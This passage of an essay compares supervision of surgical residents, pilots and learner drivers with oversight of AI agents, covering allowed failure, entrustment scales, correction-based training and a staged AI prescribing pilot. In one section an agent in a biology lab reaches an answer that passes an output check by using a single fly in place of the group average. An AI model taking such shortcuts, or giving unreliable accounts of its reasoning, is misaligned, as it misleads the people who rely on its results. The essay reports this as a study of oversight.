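The trainee may not notice that a critical moment has arrived. In the scene with the bleeding bile duct, the surgeon's silence was the only signal, and three people missed it. Moulton's team suspect that this is one reason some trainees "plow through procedures" without slowing down where they should. A surgeon who is concentrating hard may also stop teaching just when there is most to learn. The surgeon could share some of their foresight in a few seconds by saying aloud, "this is the part where people injure the duct."

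### Knowing the usual mistakes

Someone can be very good at a task without knowing how beginners get it wrong. The best evidence for this comes from schools. For *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning in Middle School Physical Science Classrooms* (2013), Philip Sadler and colleagues gave science questions to 181 American teachers and their 9,556 pupils. The teachers had to give the right answer and predict which wrong answer pupils would choose most often.

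On questions with one very popular wrong answer, pupils learned much more if their teacher could identify that answer than if the teacher only knew the right one. On questions without a popular wrong answer, knowing the subject was enough. This makes it harder to argue that the teachers who knew the mistakes were simply better in general. However, a flight instructor may have only two seconds to act on such knowledge, while a science teacher has days.

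Knowing a common mistake can let a flight instructor watch fewer instruments. A pilot who is going to land short is tempted to raise the nose to stretch the glide, as the pilot at LaFayette did. An instructor who expects this can watch the nose and the airspeed as soon as the aircraft looks low, while one who knows only how to fly the approach well has to work out what is going wrong as it happens.

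Skilled pilots don't automatically know how students fail. Erickson (2007), in *Handing Over the Controls*, interviewed 22 American flight instructors, a group with little formal preparation for teaching, about what they knew and believed about teaching adults. Such interviews don't measure whether better-prepared instructors would catch more mistakes, but they make it unsafe to assume that a licensed instructor has a good knowledge of how students fail. Experts may even be at a disadvantage, because a surgeon who doesn't notice that part of an operation has become automatic will probably find it hard to say what makes that part difficult for a beginner.

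### Knowing this learner

A surgeon has to gather much of the third kind of knowledge during the operation. Chen, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Resident Autonomy in the Operating Room*, interviewed 43 expert surgical teachers from 21 American institutions about how they decide whether a resident may continue. Most described a three-step process. The surgeon watches the resident's performance for "red flags", assesses whether the resident can be trusted with what comes next, and then either lets the resident proceed or takes over.

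Suppose a resident freeing a gall bladder starts pulling harder than the tissue needs. Chen and colleagues recommend involving the resident in assessing the problem before deciding whether to take over. The surgeon could, for example, ask which structure lies behind the tissue. A good answer suggests that the resident knows where the danger is but has a clumsy grip, so a word about the grip may be enough. If the answer is wrong, the resident could make the next cut in the wrong place.

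Surgical teachers start assessing a resident before the operation. In *Assessing Residents' Readiness for OR Autonomy* (Chen, Sullivan and colleagues, 2017), 15 expert teachers described what they find out before the final safety check that precedes the first cut. They looked at the resident's personal characteristics and medical knowledge, and at evidence from outside the current case. They used this to decide how much the resident could do at the start, then adjusted it for their own situation and the circumstances of the day. In *Entrustability in the OR* (Chen, 2017), 25 gynaecological surgeons described three sorts of evidence: the resident's effort and engagement, knowledge and plan for the operation, and technical skill. They gathered it by watching, asking questions and inquiring indirectly.

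Supervisors can form a view of a trainee quickly. In *Supervisory knowing in practice across medical specialities*, a surgeon describes junior doctors who start on a Monday, are watched closely all week, and do the ward round by themselves at the weekend. Supervisors also judge skills using evidence that is only loosely related to them. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* found that when a resident gave a poor spoken summary of a patient, senior doctors took it as a sign of poor clinical judgement and supervised that resident more closely. They also trusted confident residents more.

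Confidence is an ambiguous sign because surgeons are also wary of too much of it. One surgeon in the review by Ealing and colleagues keeps a closer eye on "the cowboy or cowgirl". Another, a woman, admitted she was biased toward thinking that male residents tended to be overconfident and female residents underconfident. A supervisor with that belief could interpret the same hesitation differently in a man and a woman. The review cites one study in which female trainees received less independence than male trainees, and others that found no significant difference.

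What surgeons say also differs somewhat from what they do. Chen's teachers describe judging the resident carefully, but Godfrey and colleagues found that takeovers varied with the attending's style and not the resident's skill. Godfrey's study was very small, and Ealing and colleagues rated the quality of Chen's 2019 study four out of ten. Both accounts could be partly true, since Chen's teachers acknowledged that their own experience and comfort affected how much they allowed residents to do. Most attendings probably do assess the resident, but differ in how worried they must be before they act.

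### Eight driving assessors in the back seat

One way to test whether this foresight works on machines is to have expert supervisors oversee one. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, did something close to this on Dutch roads in November 2024. Eight professional assessors, who train new driving examiners, supervised a system meant to behave like one that drives itself in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets drivers look away until it signals them to take over.

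A professional driver was actually driving. The assessor sat behind a partition in the back, at a dummy steering wheel and pedals, and saw the road ahead on a television screen. An experimenter in the next seat changed the system's display with a hidden keyboard. The display turned orange or red, with a sound, when the assessor was supposed to take over by pressing two buttons on the wheel. The assessors talked throughout about what they were seeing and thinking. The written instructions had told them that the system was simulated, so they were knowingly playing along.

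The system asked for a takeover on 84 occasions. The assessors also took over 43 times without being asked. The researchers grouped what they said into five themes:

1. After a request, they immediately checked the mirrors and blind spots to see how much room they had.
2. They wanted to know why the system had asked, and were confused when they couldn't see a reason.
3. They took over unasked when the car drove too timidly for the traffic around it, for example by leaving a large gap.
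4. They went on watching the road even though they were allowed not to.
5. They needed to be sure whether they or the system was driving, and that pressing the buttons had worked.

The examiners' knowledge of driving carried over easily to the machine. They saw gaps opening and merges coming, just as they would with a human driver. But they knew much less about how the machine behaved. One was surprised by a request and guessed that the system had reacted to a motorcyclist. Another ruled out speed, because the car was still below 60, and gave up looking for a reason. The experimenters were allowed to make some requests at random, so sometimes there was no reason to find. An examiner can usually work out what a puzzling candidate must have seen or missed, but that habit doesn't help much with a system whose failures have causes the examiner can't observe.

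The study is weaker evidence of how well the assessors would have rescued the car, because their wheel and pedals could not steer or brake it. The count of 43 unrequested takeovers also depended on the experimenters, some of whom let situations develop for longer than others. The sessions averaged 73 minutes, which may be too short for boredom to set in, and having to talk probably kept the assessors alert. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and add that the assessors' training makes them unusually watchful. One assessor called his own alertness an occupational quirk. In another on-road study that the paper cites, new users of a simpler driving aid reported doing more things besides driving the longer they used it.

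A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, found the five themes in the transcripts. A researcher checked the quotations against the recordings, and other models produced broadly similar lists when given the same request. However, that request asked for "human requirements", so the themes naturally describe things the assessors needed. Nobody compared the themes with ones a person had drawn up independently. The counts of takeovers and the assessors' own words are firmer evidence than the grouping into themes.

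### Whether people can predict an AI model's mistakes

The assessors had about an hour with an unfamiliar system. People who use a model for longer might learn how it tends to behave, but only if they draw the right conclusions from what they see it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 judgements from people who saw a model get something right or wrong and then predicted where else it would succeed. People generalised in consistent ways, but where mistakes had serious consequences, the more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people chose to give them.

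Someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always add up a bill, so we are used to inferring easy skills from hard ones. When a model impresses people with a hard answer, they trust it with easier questions, including some it gets wrong. They trust a weak model less, so they have fewer chances to be disappointed by it. The models in that study are now several generations old, so we can't use it to estimate how often current ones surprise people. But people's habit of inferring one skill from another has presumably changed less.

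People also struggle to tell whether an answer in front of them is right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people were better at judging whether the answers were right.

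This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge an agent the way surgeons judge a resident. Surgeons give more freedom to trainees who sound confident and explain what they are doing. One trainee in the review by Ealing and colleagues was allowed to do far more after starting to describe every step aloud. This commentary is decent evidence of understanding because a resident finds it hard to talk fluently and sensibly through an operation they don't understand, but a language model can produce fluent commentary on almost anything. However, both of these studies concern single answers, and an agent provides more evidence because it also runs commands and changes files that someone can inspect.

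### How scientists notice an agent going wrong

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) show what such an inspection involves. They did their fieldwork for Data & Society, a research institute, in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code do ordinary laboratory work. The scientists there give an agent a task, let it run without watching it continuously, then examine the results and the record of what it did.

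In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed, then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

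The agent needed luck to get the right answer this way. If five flies move at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres per second, the average is 10. An agent that uses only the middle fly gets the right answer, but one that uses only the fastest is out by 60%. So a correct result here is weak evidence that the agent will be right about the next batch of flies, just as a lucky landing is weak evidence that a student can land well.

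Finding such a shortcut can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh mention a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, more than 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour. Asking the agent to summarize its reasoning is quicker but unreliable, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

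The project's lead researcher, Ryo, had a faster check for another task, in which the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. He looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has already gone wrong and the labels aren't worth reading. Ryo only needed to know how flies walk, not to predict what the agent would do. The driving assessors used the same kind of knowledge, which depends on expertise that many users of agents lack.

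A scientist can't find every mistake by looking at the graph. One programming language the lab uses counts from zero and another from one. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this puts every label one video frame early or late. Suppose a leg is on the ground for ten frames and in the air for the next ten. Shifting the labels by one frame makes two in every twenty wrong, when the foot lands and when it lifts off. The code runs without errors and the graph looks almost the same. To find this mistake, a scientist has to know it is common and look for it, much as the science teachers had to know the popular wrong answer.

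Lists of common mistakes are therefore worth keeping for agents as well as for learners. This mistake is easy to list because human programmers make it too. Shortcuts like the single fly are harder to anticipate because a trained biologist would be unlikely to take them. An individual agent is also harder to know than an individual resident. The same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and a small change in a task's wording can alter the result. The lab therefore tests whether an agent can succeed repeatedly, with both identical and reworded instructions. A developer can also replace the underlying model, and some of what users have learned about the agent may then no longer apply.

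Scientists can instead use their foresight to write instructions telling the agent how to do each step. The team argued about how detailed these should be. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that very detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' thinking. Who gets credit would not matter in everyday use, and in one small trial the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions. But writing out every step takes much of the time that the agent was supposed to save. Instructions also prevent only the mistakes that someone has thought of, and a biologist who routinely averages fly by fly may not think to tell the agent to do so.

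## Letting a learner make a mistake

Supervisors sometimes see a mistake coming and let it happen. In *Allowing Failure as an Unspoken Pedagogy in Residency Training*, Klasen (2024) describes supervising a fifth-year resident who was removing a gallbladder. Klasen had warned her that the patient's fatty liver would tear easily. When the resident pulled too hard anyway, Klasen decided within a second not to repeat the warning, because she was confident that the resident could stop a minor bleed. The liver tore and bled slightly, the resident dealt with it, and the patient went home after the usual two days. Weeks later, the resident could still explain in detail what she had learned.

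Klasen calls this allowed failure. In the definition she developed with her colleagues, a supervisor sees that a trainee is about to make a mistake, could intervene, and chooses not to because the gain for the trainee seems to outweigh the possible consequences for the patient. In the first version, the supervisor chose this "deliberately". Many supervisors said they had decided without much conscious thought, so Klasen later removed the word and added that intuition and a changing mix of factors influence the choice.

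A mistake that the supervisor doesn't notice is therefore not an allowed failure. The instructor in the low-flying Piper doesn't fit the definition either, because he wasn't trying to teach anything by waiting. An allowed failure also differs from a planned exercise, in which a teacher sets up the difficulty in advance, usually where nobody can get hurt. Nursing students in *Perception of simulation-based training as a replacement for clinical practice training* valued simulations because they could learn by trial and error, which is not acceptable with real patients. The supervisors in Klasen's study let mistakes happen in real work, but none described deliberately causing one.

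Negligence is harder to exclude. A supervisor who lets a mistake happen out of laziness falls outside the definition, because the motive is wrong. But the assessment of gain and risk depends only on what the supervisor believes, so someone who badly underestimates the danger still meets the definition and may also be negligent.

### What supervisors let happen

Klasen interviewed 19 clinical supervisors from 11 institutions in Switzerland and Canada, including surgeons, emergency doctors and a psychiatrist. Seventeen said they let trainees fail to help them learn. The other two denied it but described cases that fit the definition. One supervisor estimated doing it about once a week.

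This study contains 48 examples of permitted failure, although Atkinson and Smink count 79 in *Allowing failure so trainees can thrive*, an editorial published alongside it. The supervisors did tell 79 stories of failure in training, some from their own time as residents, but Klasen excluded 31 that didn't fully meet the definition.

The mistakes involved operations, drug doses, diagnoses, treatment plans and conversations with patients. One supervisor let a trainee order smaller doses of potassium than the patient needed, knowing that a scheduled blood test would show the shortfall. Another would keep quiet if a trainee doing an ultrasound missed a harmless growth in the liver, but would speak up at once about anything that looked like cancer.

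In most cases, the supervisor had anticipated the consequences. One surgeon saw that a trainee, despite being warned, was about to injure blood vessels in the abdominal wall. The surgeon let it happen, knowing how to close the vessels afterwards, and the patient was left with pain and a large bruise. In 22 of the accounts, the supervisor let the mistake begin and then stepped in before the outcome became unacceptable. During a caesarean section, for example, an obstetrician saw that the way the trainee was reaching into the womb would never bring the baby out. She let the trainee try, then took over. The next night the same trainee corrected that mistake but misjudged the baby's position, and the obstetrician took over again after about 20 seconds.

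The supervisors thought the harm was small, but the consequences they listed included bleeding, repeated needle punctures, sedation that was too deep and delays in treatment. Nobody checked their judgment against patients' records or asked the patients. Klasen also looked for people who were interested in the subject and willing to talk about it. She remarks that some spoke as though they could fix anything, which is "almost certainly inaccurate".

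### How they decide

In a second analysis of the same interviews, Klasen examined how supervisors choose which mistakes to allow. Most said they decided quickly, based on a feeling. Looking back, they named four influences: the patient, the trainee, their own state and the surroundings. The patient came first; one supervisor, for example, would let a trainee struggle with an emergency examination of the bowel only while the patient's pulse and blood pressure were stable. Supervisors were also less willing to allow mistakes when the trainee seemed reckless or when they had no time to discuss the mistake afterwards.

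Klasen could not predict from these influences what a supervisor would do. The same supervisor might allow a mistake one day and prevent it the next in what looked like the same situation. One case suggests why. An obstetrician was supervising a difficult keyhole operation in the middle of a busy night when the trainee proposed a method she had never seen, and she could imagine how it would go wrong. She let him try it once, and it caused a complication that she had not planned for and had to repair. She had teaching reasons for allowing it, since she knew he was capable and thought he wanted more independence. But she also wondered whether she had been so exhausted that she "kind of gave up". If she could not tell how much of her decision was teaching and how much was fatigue, a hospital reviewing the case would struggle to tell too.

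Klasen and her colleagues found the same practice at an American children's hospital, where 19 of 21 paediatricians said they used it. Some were reluctant to let a trainee give parents wrong information, because that would damage the family's trust. Other kinds of harm seemed more acceptable to them. In one case, a trainee didn't order a scan promptly, so an abscess was drained about 18 hours late, a delay many patients would consider significant.

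### What trainees make of it

Klasen, Teunissen and two colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 trainees in Europe and Canada for *Trainees' perceptions of being allowed to fail in clinical training*. The trainees believed that supervisors sometimes let them fail, and many thought it necessary, but none could recall a supervisor saying that they did this. The trainees had to work out for themselves whether a supervisor had seen a mistake coming and, if so, why the supervisor had let it happen.

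Trainees' beliefs about why the supervisor had let them make a mistake affected what they thought they had learned. Those who believed the supervisor wanted to teach them and would not let anything terrible happen often found the experience valuable, and it could strengthen their trust. Those who suspected the supervisor of laziness or of wanting to humiliate them described it as bullying. Afterwards, supervisors mostly talked about technique, such as a better angle for the needle, and rarely about how the trainee felt. Klasen recommends that supervisors say openly that they let the mistake happen and explain how they weighed the risk.

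No supervisor had confirmed these cases, so some may have been mistakes that the supervisor missed. Trainees can also be wrong about a supervisor's motives. The interviews are therefore poor evidence of what supervisors did, but this uncertainty strengthens the case for telling trainees what the supervisor intended.

### The argument for allowing it

The case for allowing a particular mistake rests on four premises:

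1. The supervisor foresees the mistake.
2. The supervisor can repair the damage, or stop the mistake before the latest safe moment.
3. The trainee will learn more from the mistake than from a warning.
4. The gain outweighs the risk to the patient.

In the interviews, supervisors said they foresaw mistakes and usually managed to repair them. But Klasen acknowledges that researchers know little about what trainees learn from being allowed to fail. Klasen's resident had already heard the warning, so she plausibly learned something new from the torn liver. Atkinson and Smink cite a trial in which 14 medical students learned to join blood vessels. Those who worked more independently became faster than those under total supervision, and were equally skilled. This is some support for independence, but the trial was very small and did not test whether making mistakes helped them.

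Weighing the gain against the risk requires several guesses. The gain is roughly the chance that the trainee retains the lesson, times the number of later occasions when it will matter, times the harm avoided each time. The risk is the harm that remains even if the repair works, plus the chance that the repair fails times the harm that would follow. A surgeon can't put reliable numbers on any of this during an operation, but it still follows that even a small risk isn't worth taking if the trainee was going to learn the same thing anyway.

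The ethical objection to this sum is that the patient bears the risk, while the trainee and later patients get the benefit. In Klasen's case, the resident told the patient that his liver had torn. Klasen didn't tell the patient that she had let it happen, because she feared he would lose trust in his surgeons.

Atkinson and Smink reply that mistakes are inevitable. A doctor who has never dealt with one under supervision will have to face their first one alone, which may be much more dangerous for the patient. One of the paediatricians similarly said that trainees will one day be responsible for thousands of patients, and that their supervisors have a duty to those patients too.

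This is a good argument for giving trainees practice at recovering from mistakes, but a weaker one for allowing avoidable mistakes, because trainees also make plenty that nobody foresees, and simulations can provide some of the practice. It also doesn't address consent. Klasen thinks warning patients in advance would be unrealistic because it might shatter their trust. But if patients would be that upset to learn that supervisors let trainees make avoidable mistakes, we can hardly assume that they accept it. The argument is strongest when the harm is trivial and the patient knows that a trainee is operating. One of the trainees wanted hospitals to tell patients more explicitly that they are being treated in a teaching hospital, where doctors of every rank make mistakes.

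### Letting an agent make a mistake

An agent's mistakes can be much easier to repair than a surgeon's. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, an environment where its actions don't affect anything outside. If the shopkeeper's agent deletes every order there, the shopkeeper can start again. Even a mistake nobody foresaw does no harm as long as the sandbox is properly isolated. Letting an agent make mistakes in a sandbox is therefore closer to a planned exercise than to surgery, which largely removes the ethical objection.

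The objection applies again once the agent works on the real shop. A customer who loses an order is then in the same position as the patient, and may not benefit from what the agent or its developer learns. People who use agents seem to recognise this difference. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who stop an agent early to prevent mistakes, especially ones they couldn't undo.

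An agent's mistake can also teach the person overseeing it. Some users in that study did not say which brand of toothpaste they wanted until they saw the agent going against their preference. Letting it start on the wrong purchase showed them what their instructions were missing, and stopping it before the payment kept the harm small.

Whether the agent learns anything is much less certain. Suppose a mistake takes ten minutes to repair and would otherwise happen another 20 times. If the agent retains the correction, the person avoids 200 minutes of later repairs. Otherwise, the person spends the ten minutes and still has to make the same repair again.

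A correction can outlast the conversation if someone adds it to the instructions the agent receives at the start of each task, software stores it in a memory the agent consults, or a developer uses it to train the model. But an agent may not follow a correction even within a single session. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) studied blind users trying agents that operate desktop programs and found that many failures occurred because the agent carried on instead of pausing, asking a question or adapting to a correction.

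Storing a correction doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can remember it and still not act on it. *TellOnce* (2026) makes this point, drawing on real cases of people correcting programming agents. Suppose a user says "clean temporary files before finishing". A week later, in a different project, the agent has to recognise that the rule applies and that it is about to break it. *TellOnce* adds a layer of software that turns such remarks into reusable rules without changing the model. To test it, the researchers stop the learning and give the agent new tasks without further corrections. This is a sensible test for any agent, because one that can repeat a rule correctly may still not follow it.

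If a correction is going into an agent's instructions or memory, the supervisor might as well give it as a warning before the mistake happens. The note about temporary files has the same wording whether or not the agent has just left some behind. A resident may remember tearing a liver better than a warning because of how the mistake felt, but nobody has shown that a stored note works better when it follows a real mistake.

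### How corrections become training data

Training is different, because a model may need examples of situations that only its own mistakes produce. The simplest way to train a model on a task is to have it imitate recordings of an expert. Experts rarely make the mistakes a beginner does, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. After one mistake, the model is in an unfamiliar situation and is more likely to make another.

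Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar situations but, in the worst case, gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It gets about two steps wrong on average in a 20-step task and about seven in a 40-step task, so doubling the length more than triples the errors. A model that recovers immediately after each mistake averages 0.2 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.4 in the longer one.

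Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, is a method from 2011 that addresses this by collecting the expert's advice in situations the learner has reached. In the version in which a person takes over, it works like this:

1. The model learns to imitate recordings of a person doing the task.
2. It attempts the task while a person watches.
3. When it goes wrong, the person takes over and steers it back.
4. Software records each situation and what the person did in it.
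5. A developer adds these records to the earlier ones and retrains the model on all of them.
6. The new model tries again, and the cycle repeats.

In the original method, the expert also says what they would have done at every step, including those they let the learner carry out. This resembles allowed failure, because the learner must be free to make mistakes before the expert can show it how to recover. An expert who took over before every mistake would produce recordings much like the first set.

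Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to programming agents, with a larger model replacing the human expert as teacher. At each turn, either the teacher or the student was chosen at random to act, and the teacher was chosen less often as training went on. Whichever acted, the teacher recorded what it would have done, and the student trained on those answers. On a standard set of real programming problems, the two students, both small models, solved 27.3% and 29.8%, respectively 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method. Leading agents do far better, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

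Li and colleagues also tried letting the student work alone up to a certain point and then having the teacher finish the task. This method, which is more like a surgeon's takeover, roughly matched the best alternative. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) similarly has the expert model take over at a random turn, without telling it that another model did the earlier work. These results support letting a learner make mistakes during training. But the timing of the takeover didn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake in either case, so the results don't show that a person's judgment about when to step in adds anything.

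Studies with people are less encouraging about the quality of corrections. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stopped making progress, but their action was better than the one the robot was about to take in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Training a model to copy every correction would therefore teach it many actions that were no improvement. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one way to avoid this, which is to treat the start of a takeover as a penalty for what the robot was doing. This teaches the model that something was wrong without requiring the person's response to be right.

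Explaining a correction can also help. If a person takes over from a robot and sets a mug down slowly and upright, the recording doesn't show whether the speed or the angle mattered. *OopsieRecover* (2026) combines recordings with the person's explanation in words. On real robots, this raised task progress to 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, and the corrections carried over to new objects and scenes. Klasen's trainees also wanted an explanation, but mainly of why the supervisor had held back.

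An AI agent can sometimes learn from a mistake without making it. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that shows a person a preview of the robot's planned movement, so that they can take over before it goes wrong. The software then pairs the planned movement with the one the person made instead. A surgeon has no such record of the cut a resident was about to make. These pairs include no examples of recovering from damage, but a developer can collect those in a simulation, where the damage doesn't matter.

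Training on corrections also makes their effects last, including those of bad corrections. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) considers a robot that learns from several people's corrections. Some people take over completely, while others only nudge it. If a nudge moves the robot 30% of the way towards what the person wanted, 70% of the recorded action is still the robot's own choice, which reflects what earlier users taught it. The learner drivers had the same difficulty when they didn't know how much their instructor had been helping with the clutch. The paper proposes logging who corrected what and what the robot would have done, and keeping a copy of the model from before each update. Without these records, a developer who wants to remove one person's corrections may find traces of them in everyone else's.

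## Widening independence in stages

When Klasen let her resident risk a small bleed, she had already decided that the resident could remove a gallbladder with Klasen watching. Researchers in medical education call this entrustment, the decision to let a learner do a given task with a given amount of supervision. Each decision covers only one task, so the same resident might be ready to take out an appendix while the attending waits next door but still need help with every step of a bowel repair.

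### Scales for grading independence

Surgeons often grade a resident's independence on the Zwisch scale, which takes its name from the surgeon Joseph Zwischenberger. The Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons' *Perceptions of resident operative autonomy* names its four stages:

1. Show and tell: the attending operates and explains while the resident watches or assists.
2. Active help: the attending leads the resident through the operation, setting up each step.
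3. Passive help: the resident leads and the attending assists.
4. Supervision only: the resident operates without help, and the attending steps in only to keep the patient safe.

Attendings give the rating after an operation, so it records how much help they gave in that case and measures the resident's skill only indirectly. The other well-known scale, by the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate, sets out what a learner may do next time. At the first level, the learner may only watch. At the second, the learner may do the task with the supervisor in the room, and at the third, with the supervisor close enough to come quickly. At the fourth, the learner may work unsupervised, and at the fifth, the learner may supervise others.

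Aviation has the clearest threshold. On a student's first solo flight, the instructor gets out of the aircraft and can no longer take over, but may still be able to advise by radio. American rules set no minimum number of flying hours for a first solo. The student must pass a written test, and the instructor must have taught the required manoeuvres, judged the student proficient and signed the student's logbook. The signature covers only one make and model of aircraft and lapses after 90 days.

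### How two driving instructors handed over the car

Boccara and colleagues filmed two Paris driving instructors, who handed over tasks in stages and in much the same order with all four learners. The learners first took over the controls, starting with the steering wheel and ending with the clutch and gears, so a beginner could steer while the instructor still worked the pedals. Next, they had to spot junctions and obstacles and decide what to do about them. They then took over adjusting to other road users, by judging distances and speeds and anticipating what people would do.

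Navigation was the last task that learners took over. In the final lesson, two learners asked to manage a short, familiar trip, and the other two never did. Even so, the instructors had already given learners a little more control over navigation. Early on they announced every turn, but later they often named only a place and left the learner to work out which way to go.

The official French driving curriculum has 180 objectives, which instructors are supposed to teach step by step. That is hardly possible in Paris traffic, where a learner has to handle several at once. The instructors instead relied on scaffolding and on choosing where to drive.

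Boccara and colleagues counted how often the instructors intervened for each turn or overtaking. Interventions about handling the car fell throughout the training. Those about reading the situation and about other road users rose between the first and second stages, when the learners had just become responsible for those parts of the task, and then fell. By the end, the learners completed about 80% of turns and overtakings unaided. An instructor who has just given a learner more independence should therefore expect to intervene more often for a while, and needn't conclude that giving it was a mistake.

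People divide work with AI agents in a similar way, keeping most of the planning and leaving most of the execution to the agent. A driving instructor can hand over the steering wheel in the first lesson because the instructor has spare pedals and the street is quiet, but an agent's execution includes actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

An instructor who keeps choosing the route can control how hard the lesson is. Someone who divides a project into tasks for an agent can control difficulty in the same way, and hold back the tasks that touch customers' data. But Boccara and colleagues also note that French examiners give directions during the test, so learners can pass without learning to navigate. They worry about what happens when new drivers must find their way and handle traffic at the same time. Similarly, an agent that has long carried out other people's plans may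 be untested at making its own.

### What attendings base the decision on

*What factors influence attending surgeon decisions about resident autonomy* (Williams, George and colleagues, 2017) is the largest study of these decisions in surgery. It covers 7,297 operations performed by 487 residents and rated by 424 attendings from 14 training programmes. The researchers used four factors to predict how much independence the attending had allowed: the resident's performance in that operation, the attending's usual practice, the resident's year of training and the difficulty of the case. Performance was the best predictor, followed by the attending's usual practice. Together, the four factors explained 54% of the variation.

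This conflicts with the hernia study by Godfrey and colleagues, who found that takeovers did not depend on the resident's skill. Williams and colleagues studied almost 300 times as many operations, so their result deserves more weight. But in their study, the attendings who supervised the residents also rated their performance. An attending who does most of an operation leaves the resident little chance to perform well, and one who has just allowed a resident a lot of freedom may judge the result more kindly. Some of the link between performance and independence may therefore exist because independence raised the ratings.

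Both studies found that attendings differ in ways unrelated to the resident. Williams and colleagues want residents to do each procedure under many different supervisors, so that one cautious or relaxed attending doesn't decide how much they learn. Similarly, a company could have several people judge the same sample of an agent's work before letting it work alone.

Attendings and residents also disagree about what holds residents back. Senders, Brady and colleagues surveyed 60 attendings and 38 residents in one training programme for *Factors Influencing the Entrustment of Resident Operative Autonomy*. Among attendings, 72% saw residents' skill as a major barrier, compared with 32% of residents. Among residents, 58% blamed attendings' lack of confidence, compared with 17% of attendings. Attendings also believed they gave more independence than residents felt they received.

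Attending surgeons may give residents less independence than they think is right. The Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons describes a study in which attendings and residents mostly agreed on how much independence senior residents should have in six common types of operation. The residents were given that much independence in only 44% of the operations.

### Whether patients fare worse

*General Surgical Resident Operative Autonomy vs Patient Outcomes* (Kunac, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) used records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, to check whether patients were harmed when residents operated with less supervision. The records show whether the attending surgeon was scrubbed in, and so could join the operation at once. Operations by residents without a scrubbed-in attending became rarer over the years, yet the study found no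 sign that these patients fared worse.

The Bulletin describes a smaller trial with similar results. In a one-month rotation at Massachusetts General Hospital, final-year residents had their own operating time, and an attending came in only for the critical part. For appendix and gallbladder removals, serious complications and readmissions were about as common among these residents' 54 patients as among 718 patients under the usual arrangement. But 54 patients are too few to rule out a large increase in risk. If 4% of patients normally have a serious complication, about two of the 54 would have one. Doubling the risk would produce about four, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

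Surgeons' own memories are less reassuring. In the survey by Senders and colleagues, 53% of attendings felt they had seen a complication result directly from a resident's participation, although attendings and residents on average disagreed that independence puts patients at risk. These answers are compatible, because an attending who had seen only one such case in a whole career could still report having seen one. The survey had no comparison question about complications that attendings had seen other attendings cause.

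The main difficulty with the outcome data is that attendings choose which operations to hand over. In the same survey, 77% of them named the difficulty of the operation as a major barrier to independence. If residents get the easier cases, they can look as safe as attendings, or safer, even when they are more dangerous in every kind of case. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 operations, and residents cause complications twice as often as attendings in both easy and hard ones:

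| Who operates | Complications in easy operations | Complications in hard operations | Complications overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 18 of 450 (4%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 28 of 500 (5.6%) |
| Attendings | 3 of 150 (2%) | 35 of 350 (10%) | 38 of 500 (7.6%) |

The residents' overall rate is lower only because nine in ten of their operations were easy. Researchers can correct for this by comparing similar patients, but they can match patients only on what the hospital recorded. An attending who keeps a case because the tissue looked fragile may not write that down. Takeovers can also hide harm, because when an attending scrubs in to help a resident in trouble, the hospital may record the operation as a joint one and leave the complication off the resident's record.

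The findings are decent evidence that attendings do little harm by giving residents the independence they currently allow, because choosing cases carefully is part of that practice. But they are much weaker evidence that residents could safely take on the cases attendings now keep for themselves.

### An AI that prescribes for acne

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system write first prescriptions for acne, in stages much like those of a medical residency. Nolla Health, the company behind the system, accepts adults whose acne isn't severe. The system can't prescribe pills, only a cream or gel that it chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the patient's face and answers to medical questions.

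Physician supervision in Utah's AI prescribing pilot loosens as the number of patients grows, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says that the second stage covers another 500 patients, which would end it at the 600th, and that its reviews are daily.

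The system first works solo with the 101st patient. From then on, a patient may already be using the wrong cream by the time the physician reviews the case. A daily review limits the delay to about a day, which is usually acceptable for a skin cream but wouldn't be for a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

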